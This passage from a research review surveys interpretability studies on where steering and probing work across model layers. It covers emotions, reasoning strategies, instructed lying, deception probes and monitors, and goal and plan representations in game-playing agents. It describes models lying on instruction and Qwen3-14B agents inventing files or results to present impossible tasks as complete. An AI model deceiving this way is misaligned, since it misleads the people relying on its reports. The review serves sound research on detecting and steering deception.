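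The correlation may be near zero because Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points before steering. That left little to improve, so the ranking of layers may be mostly noise. HuBERT's gap between teenagers and people in their forties was larger, at 9.9 points, but none of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues re-ran lowered the error rate by as much as 0.7 points.

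We also have less reason to expect agreement here than in the emotion study. A joy direction should make text more joyful if the model uses it at all, but a speaker's sex could be perfectly readable and affect the system's output without being the reason it mishears words.

### Steering from the last layers

Steering works very well at some late layers. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered reasoning models towards strategies such as backtracking or checking an answer by a second method, adding a single SAE feature at every step while the model wrote the next 512 tokens. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, control was poor with features from shallow layers but strong and fairly stable beyond layer 20.

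Their main experiments steered at the last layer. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, three other language models judged by majority vote whether the steered text showed the intended strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. For Qwen3-8B, the steered text did so in 65% to 92% of cases, depending on the strategy. Directly raising the scores of words typical of the strategy succeeded in only 39% to 61% of cases.

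Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the features encode more than keywords. At the last layer, though, a push can directly change only token scores, though perhaps for many more tokens than a keyword list contains. The rest of the effect must come through the words the model then writes, such as "Alternatively".

Changing the last layer can have a large effect with one direction and almost no effect with another, which may explain why it worked here and failed in Qwen2.5-Omni. Fang and colleagues first kept only features that raise the scores of strategy keywords according to the logit lens, which is the kind of effect a change at the last layer can have. They also tuned the strength for each feature, starting high and lowering it until the model stopped repeating itself. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the average state for an emotion and the average state for neutral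 samples, at a fixed strength.

The same selection probably makes shallow layers look worse than they are. Few features in those layers raise keyword scores directly, as we would expect from the results of Arad and colleagues, so the search had few candidates there. The filter would reject a shallow feature that promotes backtracking through its effect on later layers.

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, chose their directions without such a filter. They studied two ingredients of jealousy in short scenarios, whether another person did better and whether the contest mattered to the narrator. For each ingredient, they took the difference between the average states for its high and low versions, removed what this difference shared with the other directions, and added or subtracted the result at every layer of eight models. The models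 then rated the jealousy in a scenario from 1 to 5.

In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, both directions reliably moved the rating from layer 23 onwards. A direction for the day of the week, included as a placebo, had little effect. Accuracy in reading the ingredients was unstable in early layers and levelled off near 100% in the middle-to-late ones, so reading and steering worked in largely the same layers. However, the outcome is a single rating, and steering near the output only has to favour one digit over another.

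### When later layers undo a push

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that a change made to a model's states at one layer can fade before it reaches the output. They had Llama-3.1-8B rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence, and trained probes to predict the ratings from the model's states. Adding the happiness probe's direction at a single layer, near layer 8 of 32, changed the probe readings at that layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings stayed the same. When they added the directions at all layers from 7 to 14, the change lasted to the output.

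They attribute the fading to self-repair, but a steady rate of repair can't explain both results. Suppose each layer removed 30% of any foreign push. Eight consecutive pushes would build up to about three times the size of one push, but 17 further layers would reduce that to less than 1% of one push. Since the change did last, the later layers must have treated it differently. Perhaps the layers that correct the push lie mostly within the steered range, or perhaps the model takes a large, consistent change for real information about the story. Testing a single push eight times as strong would help show whether the steered range or the total size of the push made the difference.

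The choice of direction also matters. When Bigelow and colleagues used the difference between average states instead of the probe's weights, a single layer was enough. This may be because a probe's weights give the direction that best separates two groups, which may not be the direction in which the groups differ most. Suppose happy and unhappy stories differ by 1 along one axis, where the variance within each group is 1, and by 0.2 along another, where the variance is only 0.01. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance along that axis, which gives weights of 1 and 20, so it points almost entirely along the second axis. If later layers mainly use the first axis, a push along the probe's direction will barely affect them.

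Bourrel and colleagues followed a similar push through Wav2Vec2, their third speech system. They pushed recordings of men towards "female" at layer 4, which raised the share that the probe at the next layer classed as female from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer, the shares with and without the push were within a point of each other, at about 40%, and the error rate had risen slightly.

Even a change that lasts to the final layer can have little effect on behaviour. In Whisper, a push raised the share of recordings that the next probe assigned to the target group from 6% to 99.9%, and it was still 97% at the last layer, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points. A shift in a later probe's output shows only that the change is still readable, so researchers have to measure behaviour to show that a layer matters for it.

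### How hard to push

Because residual stream vectors get longer with depth, a push of the same size can be large relative to the state in an early layer and negligible in a late one. A push of length 8 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 10 by 39 degrees, but a state of length 100 by less than 5. A study that uses the same size of push at every layer will therefore tend to underestimate the causal importance of features in late layers.

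The scale also differs between models. Shou and Guan used a strength of 15 for Llama and Qwen models and 3,000 for Gemma, whose internal states are much larger. They kept the strength constant across the layers of each model, so the pushes in late layers were probably smaller relative to the state. That makes the strong late effects in Gemma-3-12B more convincing. The erratic results in early layers are less convincing because a push that is too large can disrupt the computation.

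Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, show how this affects a depth profile. They asked five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters how much responsibility or blame a person deserved, and trained probes for five factors, such as whether the person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. They then added each factor's direction when the model chose between "no", "low", "medium" and "high", using a strength of 8 at every layer. A setting passed if the judgement moved the expected way in significantly more than half of the questions, compared with adding no direction, a random direction, and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

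Of 50 combinations of model, factor and question type, 33 passed at a relative depth of 0.6. Only six passed at 0.2 and nine at the last layer, although the factors remained easy to read in late layers. The low number at the last layer may be partly due to using a push of the same size at every layer. This explains the result at 0.2 less well, since the push was probably larger relative to the state there. A more likely reason is that the pushed position had not yet received much information from the story, and the information that attention brought in later outweighed the push.

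Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the push to the state:

h(l) → h(l) + α‖h(l)‖v(l)

Here v(l) is the emotion direction at layer l, with length 1. With α = 0.12, the push is always 12% as long as the state and turns it by at most about 7 degrees, so the weak results in the last layers are not due to the push shrinking relative to the state.

Even when pushes are scaled by the length of the state, they may not be comparable across layers, because much of that length can come from components unrelated to the concept. In Qwen2.5-Omni, one or two large shared components dominated the average states, and matching a sample to the nearest emotion average gave only 24% to 40% accuracy. Correcting for these components raised accuracy above 90%. Suppose states have length 100 in two layers, but the natural difference between joyful and neutral states is 3 in the first layer and 12 in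 the second. A push of 12 is 12% of the length in both layers, but it is four times the natural difference in the first and equal to it in the second.

A researcher can instead scale the push to match how much real inputs change the concept, which shows the effect of a change of realistic size. For the more practical question of how much control a layer can give at best, the researcher can tune the strength separately at each layer. These choices can produce different depth profiles from the same model, and none of them is neutral.

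### How much of a middle band survives

Wang and colleagues call the band from 0.48 to 0.74 of network depth an architectural invariant, but three models are weak evidence for such a claim. Three steering peaks placed at random in the network would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. The evidence from MiniCPM is also doubtful. When Wang and colleagues steered it at four layers on both sides of its supposed peak, the effect was +0.022, with an interval that includes zero. Since MiniCPM hardly responds to steering, its peak may be mostly noise.

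The other studies are a better test of the band because they use different concepts and methods:

| Study | Size of the push | Where steering became effective | Near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | 12% of the state's length | Peaks at 0.63–0.74 | Close to zero in the last three layers |
| Yu and colleagues, five models | The same in every layer | Mostly 0.4–0.8 | 9 of 50 settings pass |
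| Shou and Guan, Gemma-3-12B | The same in every layer | From 0.48 | Still effective |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Tuned for each feature | Beyond 0.56 | Strong, including the last layer |

The evidence for the lower edge is fairly consistent. In all four rows, steering was weak or unreliable in the first fifth of the network and worked much better from around the middle. However, Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B successfully at a relative depth of about 0.28, though they didn't compare other layers for that method, and Cacioli's number-size direction had a larger effect at 0.16 than at 0.72. In Cacioli's task, the concept belongs to a word the model has just read, so the model can represent it early. The lower edge probably depends on how much text a model has to combine before it can represent the concept.

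The upper limit of the layers where steering works is much less certain. Steering weakened near the output when researchers used average differences between emotions, but stayed strong when they chose features for their effect on the next word. For a concept that takes several sentences to represent, the search for a steering layer can sensibly start in the middle of the network, but it should continue to the last layer.

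## Lying and deception

When a model answers honestly, its judgment of whether a statement is true matches the word it is about to write, so a probe that seems to detect one may be detecting the other. When the model lies, the two are opposites, and researchers can look for the depth at which it shifts from representing its judgment to representing its answer. Most of the experiments use short factual statements with "True" or "False" as the answer, so they usually measure the next token.

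### Where a model represents truth

A model can learn to represent truth because doing so helps it predict later text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which lowered its error on the tokens that followed. If large models learn truth for the same reason, we should expect the feature to appear well below the output, since it needs attention layers above it to affect later tokens.

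In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth feature by patching Llama-2 models. Their prompts gave a few labelled statements and then an unlabelled one, such as the claim that Chicago is in Canada. They swapped in states, one layer and position at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". In the 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, three groups of states mattered. The first was at the city's name, the second was at the final token, where the logit lens already gave words like "true", and the third was at the end of the statement and its full stop. The third group reached up to layer 15, a relative depth of 0.38. Marks and Tegmark took it as the likely place for a truth feature because it sits where the statement is complete.

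They tested this by adding truth directions to those states while the model judged whether Spanish words had the English meanings given. As in activation patching, the score is the share of a gap that the intervention closes. Here the gap is the difference in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) between false and true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from statements about cities scored 0.77 when it was the difference between the average true and average false states, but only 0.13 when it was the weights of a logistic-regression probe. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the choice of method mattered much less.

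A control makes these results harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark built another direction from text unrelated to facts, using the difference between likely and unlikely last words. It scored 0.70 in the smaller model, nearly as much as the truth direction from cities. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a push towards "likely" could look like a push towards "true". Likelihood can't explain everything, because probes for it did worse than chance on sets of statements where the true version was the less likely one.

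Directions for truth also change with depth when nobody is lying. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like how closely a city and a country are associated. "Paris is not in France" would score high on that feature although it is false. If a probe's classifications reverse between two kinds of prompt, the probe may therefore be detecting a different feature that correlates with truth in one of them.

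### The layers that turn a true answer into a false one

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) were the first to trace a lie to particular layers, in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They asked Llama-2-70B-chat, which has 80 layers, whether simple statements were true, and used the system prompt to tell it either to be honest or to lie. To rule out ignorance, they kept only statements that a smaller Llama model had judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. With the best prompts, the large model answered correctly over 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie. A model that ignored the truth would score about 50%, so a score below 5% means that the model uses the truth to pick the wrong answer.

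To get the model to lie this reliably, Campbell and colleagues started its answers with phrases such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". Without these openings, the model often responded to the lying prompts with filler words before "True" but not before "False", which biased any measurement of the next token.

Researchers trained a probe on the output of every attention head at the last token to predict whether the statement was actually true. They then tested whether probes trained on honest runs worked on lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and early-middle layers, many did, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, many scored far below chance, some as low as 10%. Accuracy that low means the probe has found a strong signal with the sign reversed, and the weights of the honest and lying probes in these layers did point in nearly opposite directions.

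For the causal test, they copied attention outputs from an honest run into a lying run on the same statement, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the patch on those layers, leaving out one head at a time, and found 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy on 50 statements. Patching only these 46 heads, 0.9% of the network's total, gave 83% correct answers, so patching the other heads in the five layers seems to have lowered accuracy.

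Layers 19 to 23 lie at relative depths of 0.24 to 0.29, just below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that we have been counting as intermediate. Most of the direct effect on the score of "True" or "False" came from much higher layers, 45 to 75, and attention layers below 40 added almost nothing directly. If Campbell and colleagues had measured only direct effects, they would have located the lying in the upper half of the network.

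Patching the attention outputs of late layers, five layers at a time, did little to restore honesty. This result is informative because swapping attention outputs doesn't guarantee an honest answer, whereas swapping the whole final state does. Patching all 30 or so layers that write the answer together might still restore honesty, and the late MLPs, which the study didn't patch, could also contribute.

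A wide patch can exaggerate a peak, as Zhang and Nanda found for factual recall, but Campbell and colleagues also tried narrower ones. Patches of one to four layers had smaller effects but pointed to the same region, with layer 19 standing out. They also deleted truth information by removing everything a linear classifier could use to detect it. Deletion changed the model's accuracy most at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29, and very little in most other places. The same region was therefore important in tests of both sufficiency (patching) and necessity (deletion).

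The patching result also depends on token position, which complicates its link to the probing result. The probes read the last token, but patching the 46 heads at that token alone raised accuracy only from 4.4% to 8.8%. Patching the last five tokens raised it to 35%, the last 15 to 70%, and the last 20 to 81%. Most of the patch's effect therefore comes from earlier tokens, and attention in later layers has to carry it to the last one. The model may settle on a false answer at those earlier tokens, and the reversal that the probes found may be that result reaching the last token at about the same depth.

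The 83% comes from the topic that supplied the 50 statements used to choose the heads. With the same prompts, the patched model scored 72% on companies and 69% on cities, but only 46% on chemical elements and 40% on inventions. The model scored only 65% on the elements even without lying, so part of that shortfall is not due to the patch. On inventions the honest score was 81%, and the patch recovered only a third of the gap between the lying and honest scores. With a different lying prompt and opening phrase, the patched model scored 89% or more on every topic. The heads clearly matter beyond the examples used to choose them, but how much they matter varies a lot with the wording.

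### Did the truth reverse, or did the answer replace it?

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates that estimate around layers 19 to 23, but they say the signal could instead represent the intended answer. In honest runs, the model always answers "True" to true statements, so a probe that has learned to read the upcoming answer can't be distinguished from one that reads the truth. In lying runs, the answer-reading probe is always wrong about the truth, while the truth-reading probe is always right. We would therefore expect the same drop in probe accuracy, from 90% to 10%, if the early probes read the truth and the late ones read the answer, even if the truth signal never reversed.

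A model that always lies can't settle this question, because its answers are the exact opposite of the truth, so either can be inferred from the other. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using models trained to make systematic errors. The models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a different rule when the name is Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Bob's answers are sometimes right, so they are not always the opposite of the truth. The study used 96 models, made by training each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions.

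Mallen and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's prompts, using only the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows Bob. In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth, even though the model was about to write something else. In later layers, they became unpredictable, and some followed the output.

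The final layer still encoded the correct answers, however. A new probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.86 there on hard questions, almost the same as in Alice's. So the model had not erased or reversed this information. The late layers contained both the truth and the coming answer, and a probe trained only on honest examples could track either one. This makes the second reading of the Llama results more likely, though Llama was instructed to lie, while the quirky models' behavior came from training, and the two may work differently.

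In a harder test, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three quarters of the gap between them.

The layers where probes gave the most reliable reading were not the ones where they gave the most control. To test whether the model used a probe's direction, Mallen and colleagues reflected the state about its average:

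h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

Here μ is the average state and w is the probe's unit-length direction. A state 3 units to the "true" side of the average moves to 3 units on the "false" side and is otherwise unchanged. The effects were erratic in early layers with every kind of probe. Directions computed from average differences influenced the output much more than the others, but their effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where they tracked the truth best.

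Mallen and colleagues suspect that the change pushes the state outside its normal range and that the errors build up over the remaining layers. Another reason may be that late directions partly represent the answer, which is easy to flip just before the output. If so, the late layers offer more control over the next word but don't show where the model uses what it knows.

### Instructed lying in smaller models

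In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared honest, neutral and deceptive instructions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's instructed answer was "True" or "False". Under all three instructions, probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama (relative depth 0.44) and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma (0.50).

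The probes can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model keeps its factual signal and that later layers change which word it selects. Each instruction had its own probe, which could use any direction that worked, so the probes would score just as well if the signal had reversed at layer 5 or at layer 25. Locating a reversal requires a transfer test like the one in Llama-2-70B, which uses the same probe across instructions.

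The change appears earlier in Long and colleagues' other measure, which splits the states into SAE features and compares the average features under the different instructions. In Llama, the deceptive instruction moved them away from the honest ones most sharply between layers 10 and 16 (relative depths 0.31 to 0.50). The honest and neutral instructions gave nearly identical features throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. That control is useful because any change to the prompt's wording will change some features. However, it doesn't distinguish a feature that represents lying from one that responds to reading the word "deceptive", and the study included no interventions that could.

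The models differed in how consistently they lied. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama answered 10% of simple statements correctly and 32% of those containing "not". Gemma answered 16% and 44% correctly, the latter close to guessing. Mistral-7B, which the researchers tested only for its answers, got 92% of the simple statements right, so it mostly did not follow the instruction. When a model lies on only some statements, features averaged over its answers mix lies with honest answers and mistakes.

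### Deception, stakes and sycophancy in one model

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) is the most direct comparison of reading and steering for this kind of behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio studied three properties in Llama-3.1-8B: deception, whether a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For reading, they took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. For steering, they added the difference between average states at each layer and chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

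| Property | Best layer for reading | AUROC at that layer | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 (relative depth 0.38) | 1.000 | 11–15 (0.34–0.47) |
| High stakes | 20 (0.63) | 0.949 | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) |
| Sycophancy | 19 (0.59) | 0.940 | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) |

The match between the best layers for reading and steering deception is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the AUROC for reading deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Layer 12 ranked first by a few thousandths at most, with ties going to the earliest layer. Bajwa and Poesio also suggest that more complex properties become readable later, but a deception probe at layer 20 would have worked almost as well as one at layer 12.

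The gap of nine or more layers for stakes and sycophancy is real, but part of it may come from how the researchers measured steering. The model read a transcript and then a question about it, such as whether the assistant had been deceptive, and the score depended on the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". The researchers steered only the transcript tokens. The answer comes at a later token, and in the patching experiments, changes to earlier tokens stopped having an effect around the middle of the network. This test will therefore favour early layers even if the model mainly uses the property in later layers, at the position where it answers.

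The test also measures the model's judgement of a transcript, which is a different thing from its behaviour. For behaviour, Bajwa and Poesio steered the same five layers while the model wrote its own replies, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 24 replies per setting from 1 to 10. The two measures often disagreed:

- In role-play scenarios with a reason to lie, the strongest push towards deception moved the model's judgement by 0.35 of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The score for deception in its own replies was 6.7 with and without the push.
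- On real conversations, the strongest push towards high stakes moved the judgement by 1.34 times the gap, but the score for behaviour rose only from 1.7 to 2.4.
- On prompts like those in the training data, the same push did change behaviour, from 4.1 to 7.5.
- A medium push towards sycophancy raised the behaviour score from about 1 to 9.7, while the judgement moved in the opposite direction. The text had largely broken down by then, with a coherence score of 2.9 compared with 9.7 at half the strength.

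Steering was therefore clearly coherent only for stakes on familiar prompts. The researchers chose layers for their effect on judgements and tested only those layers on behaviour, so we don't know which depth is best for changing what this model does. They also tried to induce the behaviour in examples that lacked it. Someone using a monitor would more often want to suppress deception, and the best layers for that could be different.

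The deception probe's training data and test results also suggest that it mainly detects a set-up that calls for deception, and much less whether the assistant's words are a lie. Each pair of training examples used the same unfinished fact, with one system prompt describing the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. On new scenarios where the prewritten answer was again identical and only the background made it a lie, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.99. When the scenario stayed the same and the answer itself was honest or deceptive, the best AUROC was 0.71.

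### Which features the answer depends on

The work described so far treats a truth direction as a single thing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split one into SAE features to see which ones the model's answers depended on. They studied layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, a relative depth of 0.48, while instructing the model to judge statements incorrectly.

The features were ranked in two ways. The first ranking used |w·d|, where w is the probe's direction and d is the feature's, which measures how much the probe's score changes per unit of the feature's strength. The second used the model's output, measuring how much the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" responded to a tiny change in the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

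Then they deleted features and counted how many answers changed:

| What they deleted at layer 20 | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings (shared) | 13% |
| 54 shared features | 27% |
| Features high in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
| The whole probe direction | 18% |

Deleting probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as much as deleting shared ones (24% versus 5%), but changed fewer answers. A monitor built on this probe could therefore react strongly to features that the model's answer hardly depends on. The probe's weights are still informative when combined with how active each feature is. Deleting a set of 16 features chosen this way changed 17.6% of the answers.

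The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%. The effect peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the features added last pushed the answer the other way.

None of this made the model more honest. Among 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12%) than "False" answers (4%).

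Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so deleting them favours "False". But in a model that works out the truth and then says the opposite, evidence that a statement is true should favour the answer "False". Features that favour "True" under an instruction to lie may therefore represent the model's upcoming answer more than the truth of the statement. That would fit a layer halfway up the network, well above the depth at which Llama-2-70B seems to switch. The experiment can't confirm this, because it covers only one layer of one model, and that model is a poor example of lying because it answers "True" nine times out of ten.

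### Lies that nobody asked for

The strongest evidence on depth comes from instructed lying, in which the prompt tells the model to answer falsely. Marks and Tegmark would class this as compliance, since the model is doing what the user asked. The lies that worry safety researchers are ones that a model chooses, with no request for a falsehood and with information in front of it that contradicts what it says. The studies cover these cases unevenly:

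| Study | Where the falsehood comes from | What the study compares across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | An instruction to lie | Probing, patching and deletion |
| Long and colleagues | An instruction to lie | Probing and changes in features |
| Tiwari and colleagues | An instruction to lie | Nothing (one layer) |
| Mallen and colleagues | Training to make one character's errors | Probing and reflection |
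| Bajwa and Poesio | A persona or scenario in the prompt | Probing, and steering of judgements |
| Li and colleagues | Neither an instruction nor an added incentive | Nothing (all layers together) |

Whether a model is instructed to lie could well affect which layers matter causally. A model with such an instruction has to combine it with the facts of the statement, and the 46 heads in Llama-2-70B may do this. Without an instruction for such heads to retrieve, the reason for the lie would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a goal the model acquired in training or from several earlier steps of a task.

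The last row of the table comes from *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents based on Qwen3-14B tasks that were impossible as stated, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. Some agents reported the problem, while others invented a file or a result and presented the task as complete. For each run, the researchers marked the first step that revealed which of these the agent would do, and used only the activations from before that step.

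Their detector averages the activations at each layer over tokens and steps, combines the averages from all layers, and compares them with those from known honest and deceptive runs. On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive, it reached an AUROC of 0.894. A version that left out the last seven steps before the one that revealed the deception did just as well (0.904). The AUROC was close to chance after the first step of a run (0.512) and rose to 0.800 after ten. The activations thus predict deception well in advance. They may reflect a plan to deceive, or they may reflect that the agent is stuck, which makes deception more likely later. Training penalized the detector for telling the kinds of task apart, but this rules out only one of the simpler explanations.

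To test for a causal role, Li and colleagues steered runs that the detector had flagged. They added the average difference between honest and deceptive runs to the latest token's state at every layer, and 56% of the deceptive runs they selected ended honestly. This is better evidence about chosen deception than anything from true-or-false questions, because it measures what the agent does over the rest of a task. But it doesn't show which depths matter, because the detector and the steering both use every layer. Steering the same runs in one band of layers at a time, with a random vector of equal size for comparison, would show whether this kind of lie also depends on the first third of the network.

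## Goals and plans

A model that lies without being told to presumably has some aim that the lie serves, and a monitor would ideally detect the aim itself. A goal representation should encode what the model is working towards, and changing it should redirect the model's behaviour towards something else. A feature that only predicts the next action doesn't meet this standard. Amplifying a "go left" feature makes an agent go left wherever it is, whereas changing the agent's goal to a new place should make it go left from some positions and right from others, depending on which way leads there.

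Plans and beliefs also shape behaviour without being goals. An agent can change its route but keep the same destination. It can also change direction because it is mistaken about where its target is, while still looking for the same thing.

We often can't tell from behaviour alone what goal an agent has. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that one with a bad goal may behave well when that serves the goal. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through small grid mazes to a target square. Some mazes contained a key that had no use. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The agent may have acquired a preference for keys, or the key may just have distracted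 it.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on intermediate layers. The probes recovered a rough map of the agent's and target's positions, along with several of the agent's next moves. After the model had reasoned in writing, they recovered the map less clearly but the next move more clearly. Since these are probing results, they don't show whether the agent uses the map to choose its moves. Researchers have tested that kind of question more thoroughly in small networks that play games, where anyone can check what the goal is.

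### Moving the target in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that guides a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, so the network seems to have learned at least two goals.

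About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze and checked the mouse's preferred move at the fork between the cheese and the corner. Across 200 mazes, the move changed 40% of the time when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

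They could also move the target by hand. When they set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the matching spot in the maze. This worked best for spots near the route to the top-right corner. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading to the chosen spot. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

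Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, and the edits do redirect behaviour. But the edits may change where the network registers cheese without changing its goal of reaching cheese. Another of their experiments suggests this. They computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the cheese weren't there. Adding it had no effect, although a stronger drive towards cheese should have made the mouse seek it more often.

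All of these edits were at the same layer. A separate post, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network and found features for actions. One channel had high activation when the mouse was about to go up. In mazes like those used in training, going up at that point was almost always the way to the cheese. In other mazes, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time but usually missed the cheese. When the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, where going up rarely helps, setting this channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

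So the same network has features halfway through that represent a place and features near the output that represent a direction, and both affect what the mouse does. We can't say which matter more, because the two studies used different edits and different measures of success. The earlier features are more informative for a monitor, because "go up" is compatible with either goal.

### Editing plans in Sokoban

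In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, these predictions trace routes that Bush and colleagues interpret as the agent's plan.

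The agent doesn't seem to store this plan as a list of moves. Probes trained to predict its action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given only the board, so the square-by-square probes were picking up more than its next few actions.

To test whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along that route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The random vectors in this comparison had a similar length:

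| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits change the agent's plans rather than its goals, since it still gets every box onto a target. The rise from layer 1 to layer 3 for box routes is also little evidence about late features in a language model, because this agent runs its three layers three times before each move and feeds the top layer's output back into the bottom one. A change at layer 3 can therefore still affect a lot of later computation.

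Bush and colleagues also tested two deeper agents, one of which had nine layers and ran them once per move. In that agent, probes could decode the box plan at layers 6 to 8, slightly better at 8 than at 6, but editing the plan worked much better at layer 6. Edits to the agent's own route worked better in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans where the boxes should go at layer 6 and then plans its own route.

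The other was a plain 24-block network with no feedback, which makes it the closest of the three to a language model. Edits to both kinds of route were very successful at the first block, but the probes did best much later, around block 10 for the boxes' routes and block 16 for the agent's own route. The agent may draft a plan in the early blocks and refine it in later ones, so that an early change affects everything after it. Bush and colleagues call this work preliminary, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that plans are always easiest to change in the middle of a network.

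### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that handles each of the 64 squares as a language model handles a token, except that attention can go in both directions.

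They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered board on which the winning move was no longer so good. They then patched one square at one layer from the altered board into the original run, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. (The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability.)

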